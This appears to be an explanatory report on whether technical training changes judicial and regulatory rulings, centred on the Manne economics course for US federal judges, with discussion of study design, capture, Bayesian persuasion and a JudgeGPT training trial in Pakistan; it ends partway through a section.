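# Does technical training change how judges and regulators rule on technology?

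## What the question is and how it can be tested

Courts and regulatory agencies make many decisions that depend on technical knowledge. A judge may have to choose between two economists' models of how a merger will affect prices, or decide whether an invention would have been obvious to an engineer in the field. Officials set limits on chemicals whose effects at low doses scientists still dispute, and both courts and agencies have recently had to rule on AI systems. Most of these judges and officials are generalists who decide cases in many fields without specialist training in most of them. A US federal trial judge, for example, may hear both fraud and patent cases.

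In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google held a monopoly in online search, had to choose a remedy. The choice depended partly on whether AI chatbots would soon do much of what search engines do. The Law Society Gazette, in *US court won't force Google to sell Chrome*, reported Mehta's admission that the court had no expertise in running search engines, trading search advertisements or engineering generative AI, and that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". Google escaped the harshest remedies because Mehta concluded that AI already threatened its business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

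Training judges and regulators is an obvious remedy. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers and courts come to rely on legal AI, reports that New York's state courts now require AI training for their whole workforce, including judges, and that more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey use at least one AI tool. But officials are close to shelving the federal judiciary's project for AI rules, Law360 reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

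It is hard to establish whether the training changes rulings and whether it improves them. Judges usually choose whether to attend, so those who do may already have differed from those who don't. If rulings move in one political direction after a course, the judges may have learned something true or adopted their teachers' politics.

### Where decision-makers have a choice

Training can change a ruling only where the judge or regulator has discretion, meaning that the law and the facts allow more than one defensible answer. Two familiar views of judging leave no room for discretion. On the formalist view, judges apply statutes and precedents as they stand. On the attitudinal view, they vote with the party that appointed them. If either view were entirely true, a course in economics would not change rulings, as Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) point out in *Ideas Have Consequences*. They doubt both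 views, partly because judges appointed by the same party often dissent from one another. Their paper, called the Manne study here, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2026. It examines the Manne program, a two-week economics course for sitting US federal judges that ran from 1976 to the late 1990s under its founder, Henry Manne.

Unclear statutes are one source of discretion. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. Under federal law, the only interest rules that applied to the bank were those of South Dakota, where its card business was based, so the case depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest". While the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. In 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and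 Citibank won. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses the case to ask how bank regulators came to see things as banks do. In 2024 the Court ended that kind of deference, so generalist judges must now settle such questions themselves.

Discretion also arises when the facts are close and two qualified experts disagree, and when a trial judge decides whether a jury will hear an expert at all. In criminal cases, mandatory guidelines held federal judges to narrow ranges of prison terms until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. For the 1990s and early 2000s, Ash and colleagues therefore look mainly at whether an offender went to prison, and only secondarily at the length of the term. State utility commissions have a different kind of choice. They set the allowed return on equity, which is the yearly profit rate on shareholders' money that a utility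 may build into its prices. Formulas from finance narrow that choice but don't settle it.

The US federal courts have three levels. About 680 judges in 94 district courts hold trials and pass sentence, each sitting alone. Thirteen circuit courts, with about 180 judges, hear appeals in panels of three, and their published opinions bind later judges in the same circuit. The Supreme Court hears roughly 100 cases a year, compared with some 67,000 in the circuit courts, so a circuit court's decision is nearly always final. An agency, by contrast, covers one subject, employs specialists, writes general rules as well as deciding individual cases, and deals with the same companies year after year. The losing side in an agency decision can often appeal to a circuit court. Researchers can attribute a sentence to one district judge and count each circuit judge's vote, but it is much harder to trace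 a five-member commission's decision to the one member who took a course.

### Courses, degrees, experience and advice

People who say that judges need "more technical expertise" may mean training, a technical degree, experience in a field, or expert help. Training here means a short course for sitting officials, which lasts days or weeks and reaches people whose careers and politics have largely formed. A technical degree takes years and comes before the appointment, and people who choose one at eighteen or twenty differ from those who choose history in ability and interests that no course supplies. Experience in a field builds up case by case, as when a judge hears fifty patent trials, and it teaches whatever the parties happen to argue. Expert help comes from staff economists, court-appointed experts or law clerks, who provide knowledge for a case without much changing what the judge knows.

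Evidence about one kind of training transfers badly to others. If judges with engineering degrees decide patent cases differently, that is weak evidence of what two weeks of lectures would do for a former prosecutor. AI tools usually come with some instruction, so the effect of the tool also has to be separated from the effect of the teaching. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to separate these effects for JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for Pakistan's trial courts. One group of judges received the assistant and a course on using it, a second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the tool-specific teaching, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the tool.

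### Knowledge, reasoning and rulings

A course can change what people know, how they reason or write, and how they rule, and it can change any one of these without the others. A judge may learn regression analysis but never hear a case that depends on it. Another may start writing about incentives and efficiency but reach the same results as before.

Researchers measure knowledge with tests, and more often with surveys in which judges report what they have learned or how they feel about the subject. Surveys are cheap, but a judge who enjoyed a course may call it useful even if they learned little. Researchers measure reasoning using the text of opinions. Ash and colleagues scored circuit court opinions by how close their wording came to a list of terms from law and economics. They concede that clerks do much of the drafting, so a change in vocabulary may begin with someone other than the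 judge, although over thousands of cases the wording still carries information about what the judge thinks.

The outcome that matters to the parties is the ruling, such as a vote for or against an agency, a decision on whether to send someone to prison, or the profit rate a utility may earn. Some measures can be mistaken for rulings. Mehmood and colleagues have surveys, about 4,000 written judgments, and district records of cases closed and appealed. The closure figures measure how fast courts work, not who won, so a court could close many more cases while deciding each one the same way.

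### Why comparing trained and untrained judges misleads

The simplest test would compare the rulings of judges who took a course with those of judges who did not. Ash and colleagues could check how misleading this would be because they had opinions and votes from before the judges attended. Judges who would later attend the Manne program already used more economics language than colleagues on the same court in the same year who never went. They also voted against labour and environmental agencies about 4 percentage points less often. A simple comparison would therefore have overstated the course's effect on language and understated its effect on agency votes. Statistical adjustment for age or party helps only with recorded differences, and a judge's interest in economics is not recorded.

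Suppose some judges on a court take an economics course at the start of 2020 and the rest never do. The table gives made-up figures for the share of cases in which each group rules against a regulatory agency.

| | 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 2020–21 (after the course) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who took the course | 46% | 50% | 56% |
| Judges who did not | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 8 | 10 | 12 |

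A researcher who has only the last column would attribute the whole 12-point gap to the course, though 10 of those points were already there in 2018–19. The trained judges' figure rose by 6 points, but their untrained colleagues' figure rose by 4 over the same years, perhaps because the agency was bringing weaker cases. A difference-in-differences takes the change in the trained group's decisions and subtracts the change over the same period in a group not trained at that time. Here that is (56 − 50) − (44 − 40), or 2 points.

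Even the 2 points may not be an effect of the course. The gap had already widened from 8 to 10 before anyone attended, and it kept widening at the same pace afterwards. Such a drift, called a pre-trend, is a sign that the training may not be the cause, and in this example the best guess is that the course had no effect. Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have moved in parallel without the course. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before the course and hope that the pattern would have continued.

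In the Manne study the calculation takes the form of a regression, which in its simplest version is

vote = (judge's usual tendency) + (court's tendency that year) + γ × (1 if the judge has already attended, otherwise 0) + error.

The first term accounts for everything fixed about a judge, such as party, schooling and temperament. The second accounts for whatever moved the whole court in a given year. γ (gamma) is the remaining change in a judge's votes after the course, relative to colleagues in the same court and year. Ash and colleagues found that judges who never attended followed a different trend, so their main estimates exclude those judges and compare judges who have just attended with others who attended earlier or would attend later. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge got in depended partly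 on the queue. Among judges who had not yet attended, neither economics language nor votes in agency cases varied with the year they would eventually attend.

This choice limits the estimates to the sort of judge who would sign up, so they don't show how other judges would have reacted to compulsory lessons. Earlier attenders are a valid comparison group only if the course's effect on them has stopped changing; Ash and colleagues tested for this problem and found little of it. A judge who was already becoming more sympathetic to free-market ideas might also have applied for that reason, and no regression on past votes can fully rule this out.

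Random case assignment helps separate a change in how judges vote from a change in the cases they hear, but it does not randomise who gets trained. If a chief judge sent the hard economics cases to whoever had just come back from the course, those judges' votes might change only because their cases had. Federal courts mostly assign cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year face a similar mix. Some scholars have questioned how random the assignment is in certain circuits, and the Manne study repeats its analysis without those circuits.

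Researchers can test the effect of training by choosing at random which judges take a course. The trained and untrained groups will then, on average, be alike beforehand in motivation and ability as well as in age and party. Mehmood and colleagues did this with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. Their control group took a general course as placebo training, meaning a course on another subject that gives the comparison group the same attention and time away from work. Without it, a difference between the groups might arise because a prestigious academy had picked out the trained judges, or because they had spent three weeks among colleagues who were keen on technology. The general course touched on machine learning and AI bias, so the comparison may slightly understate the effect of teaching about AI compared with no teaching at all.

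Randomisation leaves some gaps, because the trial could randomise only judges who had enrolled. It also assigned individual judges, while the court records count cases by district. For those outcomes, Mehmood and colleagues had to compare districts with more treated judges against districts with fewer, which brings back some of the uncertainty that randomisation had removed.

### Telling capture from learning

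If a well-designed study found that a course changed rulings in favour of business, one might suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for alleging it. The accuser should offer a model of the public interest that others could show to be false, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's gain is weak evidence of capture by itself, because industries also gain from honest mistakes and from good regulation.

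Influence can also work on sincere people. Kwak's "cultural capture" describes regulators who lean towards the views of people who seem to be their own kind, have higher status, or belong to their social circle. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, called separating this from a regulator's ordinary convictions the hard part of the work. In the late-fee case, for example, an official who sided with Citibank may have been captured, or may have been convinced by the argument that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everyone.

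For courses, the matching danger is ideological capture, in which a decision-maker lastingly adopts the values or assumptions of those who chose the teaching, beyond what the evidence taught would justify. This can happen even if nobody profits and the judge is wholly sincere. The definition includes the condition about evidence because a true lesson can have political consequences. For example, a judge who learns to read a regression may begin to reject weak statistical proof of discrimination. That counts as learning, even though employers will then win more of those cases.

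Law and economics is hard to classify as training in either skills or values because it teaches both. It helps judges see who ends up bearing the cost of a legal rule, and it also recommends economic efficiency as the goal. In accident law, for example, efficiency requires a person to take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the accident times the loss. Estimating the cost and the expected harm is a skill, but deciding that nothing else should count, such as who suffers the harm, is a value judgment that no data in the course can establish.

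So the direction of the change cannot settle the matter, but some patterns in it would help. A judge who has learned statistics should also become more willing to accept strong proof of discrimination, and one who applies the new scepticism only to plaintiffs has learned something else. It would also suggest an influence other than the facts taught if votes changed in disputes to which the lessons gave no answer, or if judges held on to a claim after economists had abandoned it. The most direct evidence would come from giving two randomly chosen groups the same factual material under teachers or sponsors with opposite outlooks, because the material could not explain a difference in their rulings.

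Kwak thought experiments that separate such motives were unlikely to be practical in regulatory policy. Courts may be more open to them than he expected. Besides the JudgeGPT trial, Kayani (2026) reports a field experiment on economics training at a Pakistani judicial academy. Kayani presents this training as a way to strengthen judges' independence from political pressure, which is nearly the reverse of the worry about capture. However, Mehmood and colleagues varied what their courses taught while keeping the sponsor the same. Ideological capture is also hard to test because, by definition, it lasts for years. A study that compares earlier with later attenders loses its comparison once the later group has attended, so Ash and colleagues say their design measures only short-run effects.

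## How a course could change a ruling

### Two theories that predict no effect

Formalism and the attitudinal model both imply that a course will change nothing. *Legal Realism for Economists* (Stephenson, 2009) applies them to an invented case. A statute guarantees overtime pay and forbids firms from firing employees for complaining to the government about unpaid overtime. An employee whose contract lets the firm dismiss her at any time complains to her boss instead, and the firm fires her.

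A formalist judge could apply a traditional rule of interpretation, that a law which mentions one thing excludes the rest, and conclude that a ban on punishing employees who complain to the government does not protect those who complain only to a boss. Formalists hold that each legal question has a right answer, and that judges disagree only if someone has reasoned badly, acted in bad faith or mistaken the facts or the law. Courts have split on almost exactly this question of complaints to an employer. The Second Circuit held in 1993 that the federal overtime statute did not protect an employee who complained only to the firm, and the Ninth Circuit held the opposite in 1999.

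Under the attitudinal model, judges decide cases according to their politics and find the legal reasoning afterwards. A pro-management judge can cite the rule about exclusion, and a pro-labour judge can answer that the employer drafted the contract as a standard form and that courts should read protective statutes broadly.

Party affects how judges vote, but less than it would have to for the model to hold. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading writer on law and economics, lists nine theories of judging in *How Judges Think* (2008) and calls all of them overstated or incomplete. In his figures for the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 2002, Republican appointees cast 42.2% of their votes in a conservative direction and Democratic appointees cast 37.6%. The gap widens on heated issues such as abortion. Judges also tend to move away from the position of the party that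 appointed them the longer they serve, which Posner calls "ideology drift". Any study of a course has to separate the course's effect from that drift.

Only the strictest forms of formalism and the attitudinal model predict that a course would have no effect on rulings, so finding an effect would refute only those forms. Formalists accept that judges get facts wrong, so a statistics course could change a formalist judge's rulings by correcting mistakes about evidence. A looser version of the attitudinal model uses ideology in place of party to explain rulings. In *The Role of the Judge in the Twenty-First Century* (2006), Posner describes ideology as a worldview that shapes a person's answers to social and economic questions, and a course might change that worldview.

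### Outcomes and the cost of justifying them

Stephenson prefers a middle position, which he takes from the American legal realists, a group of lawyers, judges and professors of the 1920s and 1930s. In their account, a judge cares about both the practical outcome and the effort of writing an opinion that other lawyers will find persuasive. The judge starts with a hunch about who should win and looks for a legal argument to support it. If that argument is too hard to make, the judge may settle for another result and feel that the law required it. Formalism is then the special case in which only one outcome can be justified, and the attitudinal model is the case in which all outcomes are equally hard to justify.

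A course could change either side of this trade-off. Suppose a judge's preference for striking down an environmental rule is worth 3 made-up units, but writing the opinion to strike it down would take 5 units more effort than upholding it. The judge upholds the rule. If a course supplies a ready argument about costs and benefits that cuts the extra effort to 2, the judge strikes the rule down without changing their mind about it. If the course instead raises the preference to 6 and leaves the effort at 5, the vote also changes. Votes alone therefore can't show whether a course changed judges' preferences or made their existing preferences easier to justify.

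Research on lawyers suggests when better arguments are most likely to matter. Stephenson cites a study that measured the quality of lawyers' Supreme Court arguments by the private grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave them. Good arguments did more to win the votes of justices whose views were already fairly close to the lawyer's position. In another study, the quality of the lawyers mattered more in cases that got little press coverage. Stephenson warns that both measures of quality are crude. Still, if a course works as good advocacy does, it should have its largest effects in little-publicized cases and on judges who already lean toward the side it helps.

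Posner thinks many judges begin by asking which decision would have good consequences and only then check whether statutes or precedents block it. A course about consequences would inform the first step of these judges' reasoning. It is uncertain how many judges work this way, and Levi (2009), in the *Duke Law Journal*, asks whether Posner's generalisations rest on enough data to pass the courts' test for expert testimony.

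### Five channels

**New facts or skills.** Posner says that few judges are ready for the technical questions that science will raise, because law schools stress rhetoric and most law students have a weak scientific background. A judge who learns what a confidence interval means can spot an expert who misreads one. New facts or skills should make opinions more technically accurate and reduce errors. They should help whichever side has the better evidence and have no effect in cases without technical evidence.

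Economics can also make a judge notice effects that the parties barely mention. In contract law, the theory of efficient breach holds that a party who breaks a contract should compensate the other side but pay no further penalty, since the breach may leave everyone better off. In criminal law, the theory of deterrence holds that a penalty deters a crime only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If a fraud yields $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the penalty must be worth more than $10,000 to deter it.

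A framework this general should affect rulings in cases the course never covered, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A judge trained in economics may favor longer sentences to deter crime, but may also consider the burden of prison on taxpayers and families and the work that prisoners can't do. For this reason, Ash and colleagues declined to predict whether economics training would make criminal sentences longer or shorter.

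A course could change a judge's goals. A judge who has learned economics may see that a rent cap will reduce the supply of flats and still read the law generously, because current tenants matter more to that judge. A judge who has adopted efficiency as the goal will read it narrowly. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, found signs of such a change among students at Yale Law School, which assigned them to first-term instructors at random. The students played games in which they divided money between themselves and someone else, and the cost of giving varied. Those whose instructors stressed economics cared more about the total payout and put more weight on their own payoff, while those whose instructors drew on the humanities cared more about equal shares. But these were students playing a game after a term of teaching, and two weeks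 of lectures may have less effect on a sitting judge.

A course could change rulings by making judges more confident about assessing expert evidence. Upholding an agency's decision usually takes less work than explaining why the agency was wrong, so a judge who can't follow the agency's analysis has a strong reason to defer. After a course, the judge may feel able to challenge the analysis, or to accept a sound statistical study that once looked like trickery. Confidence can also grow faster than skill, in which case errors rise. A judge who has only become more confident would be readier to overrule an environmental agency both when campaigners sue it for being too lax and when a factory sues it for being too strict. If only the factories benefit, it is more likely that the course changed the judge's goals.

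**Ties to teachers, networks and clerks.** A course introduces judges to professors, one another and organisations that stay in touch. The centre that ran the Manne program sent judges more material afterwards and invited them to later events. Professors can also recommend young lawyers as clerks. Ash and colleagues cite evidence that Supreme Court justices sometimes vote differently when the ideology of their clerks changes. These ties could change rulings on subjects the course didn't cover, and the wording of opinions might not change until a new clerk arrives.

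Students do not automatically adopt their teachers' politics. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) used transcripts from a US state university and relied on roughly random variation in when instructors taught each course. Taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which the researchers treat as no effect. However, a student could adopt a teacher's view of efficiency without changing party, and no sponsor had chosen these instructors for their outlook.

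The table lists the effects we would expect from each channel. The entries are deductions from how the channels work, and real courses may combine several channels.

| Channel | Language of opinions | Direction of rulings | Unrelated cases | Errors | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts or skills | Technical terms, used more accurately | Towards the better evidence, whichever side has it | No change | Fewer | Fades without practice |
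| Framework for consequences | More about incentives and side effects | Depends on which effects the course taught judges to notice | Change wherever a ruling affects behaviour | Fewer where the framework fits, more where it doesn't | Long, because most cases give practice |
| New goal | Efficiency becomes a reason in itself | Consistently towards the goal | Change where efficiency conflicts with fairness | Hard to score, because the dispute is about values | Long, even if the facts change |
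| Confidence about experts | More criticism of experts' methods | Less deference, whoever benefits | Change wherever experts appear | Depends on whether skill keeps up | May outlast the skill |
| Ties and clerks | Changes as clerks come and go | Towards the network's views | Change even on subjects not taught | No clear prediction | As long as the ties last |

### How an honest course can favour its sponsor

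A course can influence rulings through any of these channels even if the teacher is honest. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who reports every finding truthfully can still sway a listener in their own favor by choosing what to investigate. This holds even when the listener knows the motive and is perfectly rational, using Bayes's rule to update probabilities as new evidence arrives.

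In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must by law report the full results to the judge.

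With no investigation, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an imperfect one. When the defendant is guilty it always points to guilt, and when the defendant is innocent it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7. Among 100 defendants, the result points to guilt for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the judge who sees that result concludes

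P(guilty | result points to guilt) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The conviction rate is 60%, although everyone knows that only 30% are guilty.

No investigation can produce more convictions. The judge's belief in guilt after seeing the evidence must, on average, equal the belief beforehand, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the judge convicts a share q of defendants and needs a belief of at least 0.5 each time, then 0.5 × q cannot exceed 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate either. Acquitting everyone gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, and so does following the prosecutor's evidence, which replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

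To apply this to a course, suppose a business foundation wants judges to strike down regulations. Judges believe that 30 of every 100 rules waste money, and without the course they would uphold all 100. The foundation pays for a course in a method of evaluating rules that counts every cost of compliance but leaves out benefits that are hard to price. All 30 wasteful rules fail under this method, and so do 30 of the 70 worthwhile ones. The lecturers explain the method accurately, including its rate of false alarms, and never hide a result that favours the agency. A rational judge will still strike down all 60 rules that fail. Ash and colleagues suggest that academic norms gave the Manne program this kind of credibility, because judges could trust economists to report whatever the analysis showed.

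They draw on another example from the same paper, in which a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician and does best to fund either a fully revealing study or none. That example explains why a sponsor might pay for honest teaching, but not why the average ruling would shift. The politician chooses a point on a scale, so the effects of good and bad news cancel out and the average policy doesn't change. The prosecutor gains because the verdict is yes or no, and evidence of innocence doesn't hurt the prosecutor when the judge was going to acquit anyway. Votes for or against an agency are like the verdict, while a utility's allowed return on equity is like the politician's choice.

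The analogy with a curriculum is weak in several places. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Judges on a course see the syllabus but may not know which topics or lecturers the organisers considered and dropped. The model also assumes that everyone starts from the same belief and that the prosecutor knows it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. With a conviction threshold of 0.5, that rate is consistent with a true share of guilty defendants anywhere from 20% to 70%. A course's sponsor is likely to know even less about the beliefs of hundreds of judges. If those beliefs were mistaken, an honest course would change the average ruling just by correcting them.

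In general, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can reach is the prior belief divided by the threshold. A judge who demands a probability of 0.9 before convicting would convict at most 33%, hardly more than a perfect investigation would yield. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge greatly fears wrongful convictions, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that fear. This kind of persuasion should therefore work better in civil disputes, where the better case wins, than in criminal trials. It is also fragile in court, because a judge left exactly at the threshold gains from even a little more information, which the opposing lawyer can provide.

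Perhaps the biggest difference is that a prosecutor presents evidence about one defendant, while a course teaches judges how to interpret evidence that the teacher will never see. Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies persuaders who offer interpretations before their listeners see the evidence and who don't control what that evidence will be. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study people who propose a model to explain data the listener already has, and assume that listeners prefer whichever model fits the data best. Listeners can then choose a false model that fits well over a true one that fits badly. Competition does not necessarily help, because rival persuaders tend to propose models that fit the data so well that listeners hardly change their minds. A second course with the opposite slant might therefore leave judges' views roughly as they were before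 either course.

These models differ from Kamenica and Gentzkow's on whether persuasion can harm the listener. In their model, a rational judge never expects to do worse by listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harmed the people it targeted, limited rationality would be the likely reason. A course that did such harm would lead judges to make more mistakes than before. If trained judges ruled for the sponsor more often but made no more mistakes, they could be rational and have drawn only the conclusions the lessons justified.

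## The economics course for US federal judges and its effect on their rulings

### The course

The Manne program, officially the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, was the main program of the Law and Economics Center, which opened at the University of Miami in 1974 and later moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University. Ash and colleagues base their description of the course on annual reports, press coverage and judges' letters. Early courses lasted three weeks and later ones two, and the Center ran one or two a year until 1998. A New York Times reporter who wrote about 19 judges on one of the three-week courses said that classes ran six days a week, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes ending after ten at night, and that the course covered a full college semester of material. The Center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, but Thomas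 Curran, a district judge, recalled his wife saying that she saw no more of him there than at home.

The course covered introductory economics, its uses in law and a little statistics. Judges studied supply and demand, monopoly, regulation, expected value and externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. They also learned the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient outcome whichever of them the law favours. The readings came from textbooks such as Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's *Law and Economics*. According to the draft that Ash and colleagues circulated in 2022, the little criminal law in the course followed the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence, and the syllabi did not cover behavioural economics or the danger of deterring people too much.

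The lecturers were eminent, and not all were conservatives. Milton Friedman, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz taught there, and so did Paul Samuelson, the best-known liberal economist of the time. Friedman always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs. Henry Butler, a former director, told Ash and colleagues that Samuelson usually talked about personal investment. Orley Ashenfelter, a labour economist, showed how the weather predicts the quality and price of wine. George Priest, a Yale law professor who taught on the course regularly, wrote that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". He thought Manne had chosen the topics shrewdly, because the liberals spoke on subjects far from their usual ones.

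Alchian's lectures could tie a lesson in economics closely to a value judgment. He asked the judges to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to crush it. He argued that cleaner air would raise rents by $20 a month in Watts, a poor and mostly black district, so tenants already used to the smog would lose their discount. The point about rents is useful because the gains from a clean-up can go to landlords. But his conclusion also requires that the tenants value clean air at less than $20 a month, which the theory of rents does not show. Farrell (2018) quoted the passage in *Law and Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, and a reader replied that the long-run benefit to the tenants' health was worth far more than the extra rent.

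Judges of both parties praised the course. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but said they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. The organisers described the course's purpose in different ways. Butler told each class at the end that, if they did their job properly, "there really should not be many different results in your cases", but the Center's 1982 annual report quoted an appeals judge who had reviewed six months of cases and felt better able, because of the course, to decide half of them in whole or in part.

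Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in order of application. Corporations and conservative foundations paid much of the cost, and he did not want to appear to be recruiting particular judges for his donors or favoring appeals judges over trial judges. Judges had to queue for places from 1977 until the late 1980s. Forty per cent of federal judges had attended by 1990, and by the late 1990s about half of all circuit court cases had at least one judge on the panel who had attended. Much of this account of admissions comes from *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999). Butler had run the program, and the case for treating the year of attendance as partly accidental rests on his word.

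### The comparison

Ash and colleagues used about 200,000 published circuit court cases from 1970 to 2005 and 1.03 million district court criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They took attendees' names from Butler's history and the years of attendance from annual reports, some of which they obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The figures below come from their October 2024 manuscript, whose abstract is almost word for word the same as the one in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

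The main estimates use less evidence than the totals suggest, because they include only decisions that judges who attended the course made within six years before or after it, or five years in the district courts. That leaves 5,267 opinions, 2,639 votes in agency cases and 70,784 sentences. Some of these don't affect the estimates either. For example, if only one attending judge on a circuit court voted in agency cases in 1981, those votes drop out because there is no one to compare that judge with.

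Leaving out the judges who never attended removes many more observations. Ash and colleagues think these judges followed a different trend because they were picking up economics from other sources. Some had studied it at law school, and others had young clerks who had. Antonin Scalia never took the course, but as an appeals judge in 1985 he was already using cost-benefit reasoning about car safety standards. Excluding such judges is reasonable, but the estimates then measure only the effect of attending compared with attending at another time. A judge who never went might have learned much the same things a few years later.

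The second choice, which mattered more, was to weight the data so that each judge counts equally in each year. If one judge votes in a single agency case during a year and another votes in ten, the single vote has as much influence on Ash and colleagues' estimate as the other ten together. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how the course affected the average judge. Without the weights, the estimate is closer to the effect on the average case. The two estimates should be similar if the course changed most judges by about the same amount.

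The table gives the main estimates and shows what happens to them without the weights, and with judges who never attended the course added to the comparison group. An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the course had no effect.

| Outcome after the course | Main estimate | Without weights | Never-attenders included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language, in standard deviations | +0.36* | +0.10 | −0.06 |
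| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, in percentage points | +15.7* | −0.8 | +10.4* |
| Conservative votes in economics cases, in percentage points | +30.4* | +22.5 | −4.9 |
| Prison sentence imposed, in percentage points | +6.1* | +6.6* | +4.4* |

These figures measure the effect of entering the program, including any advanced courses a judge took later, not just the two weeks of lectures. Judges had to take the basic course before the advanced ones on quantitative methods, antitrust, corporate finance, insurance and public health. Too few judges took any one advanced course to analyze it separately, and Ash and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from these courses.

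### Economics in the opinions

To measure economics language, Ash and colleagues started from eleven terms the legal scholar Robert Ellickson had used to identify law-and-economics articles, among them "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Most opinions contain none of these terms, so counting them would give nearly all zeros. They therefore used word embeddings, which position each word according to the words it tends to appear with. "Market", for example, is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. An opinion scores highly if its words lie close to Ellickson's terms. As a check, they ranked about 80,000 sentences by the same method, and two of the top ten were by Posner.

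After the course, attenders' scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation relative to other attenders. The increase was nearly half a standard deviation before 1987, and almost 0.8 in courts and years where fewer than about 15% of colleagues had attended, as one would expect if the material was newest to those judges. Measured year by year, the increase is statistically clear for three years after the course, but over the judges' whole careers it is close to zero.

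The effect may have faded because judges forgot what they had learned, or because their colleagues caught up. In their 2022 draft, Ash and colleagues favour the second explanation, because economic vocabulary was spreading through the whole judiciary. If they are right, the course made a change that was coming anyway happen a few years earlier. The study's design captures only short-run effects, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

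The strength of the language result is doubtful. It is not statistically significant without the weights. Ash and colleagues attribute this to heavier caseloads in later years, when the effect was weaker. The result also disappears when judges who never attended are added to the comparison. A second measure uses a model trained to distinguish labour and regulatory cases from others, and scores opinions by how much they read like such cases. On that measure, the effect in the years around the course is small and not significant, but a rise of about 0.11 standard deviations persists over whole careers. The first measure instead shows a temporary increase. Variation in one measure explains only about 1% of the variation in the other, so the two can hardly be capturing the same habit of mind, and their agreement on the direction of change is weak confirmation.

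Ash and colleagues also counted quantitative and statistical terms, such as "median" and "standard error", in published opinions. As a group, judges who took the course did not use these terms more often afterwards, and may have used them less, though Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". The judges' writing also did not become more like law-review prose in general. They seem to have adopted the vocabulary of incentives, costs and efficiency, which suggests that the course gave them a framework or a goal more than a technical skill.

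### Votes against labour and environmental agencies

In 1993 the Fifth Circuit heard a dispute over who should pay for a new water supply after chemicals had contaminated the groundwater. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to recover the cost from local firms. Judge Grady Jolly, who had attended the course and written warmly about it, called the agency's decision to build the new supply arbitrary and capricious, and objected to its "unrestrained spending discretion". Later courts have cited the opinion more than 200 times. The opinion reads as if Jolly had been taught to ask what a rule costs, but many judges who never took the course have also ruled against the EPA, and nobody knows how he would have ruled without it.

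Ash and colleagues looked at all the appeals they could find involving the EPA or one of five labour bodies, including the National Labor Relations Board. Law-and-economics scholars of the period strongly criticised both environmental and labour regulation, so the program's influence should have been easiest to see in these cases.

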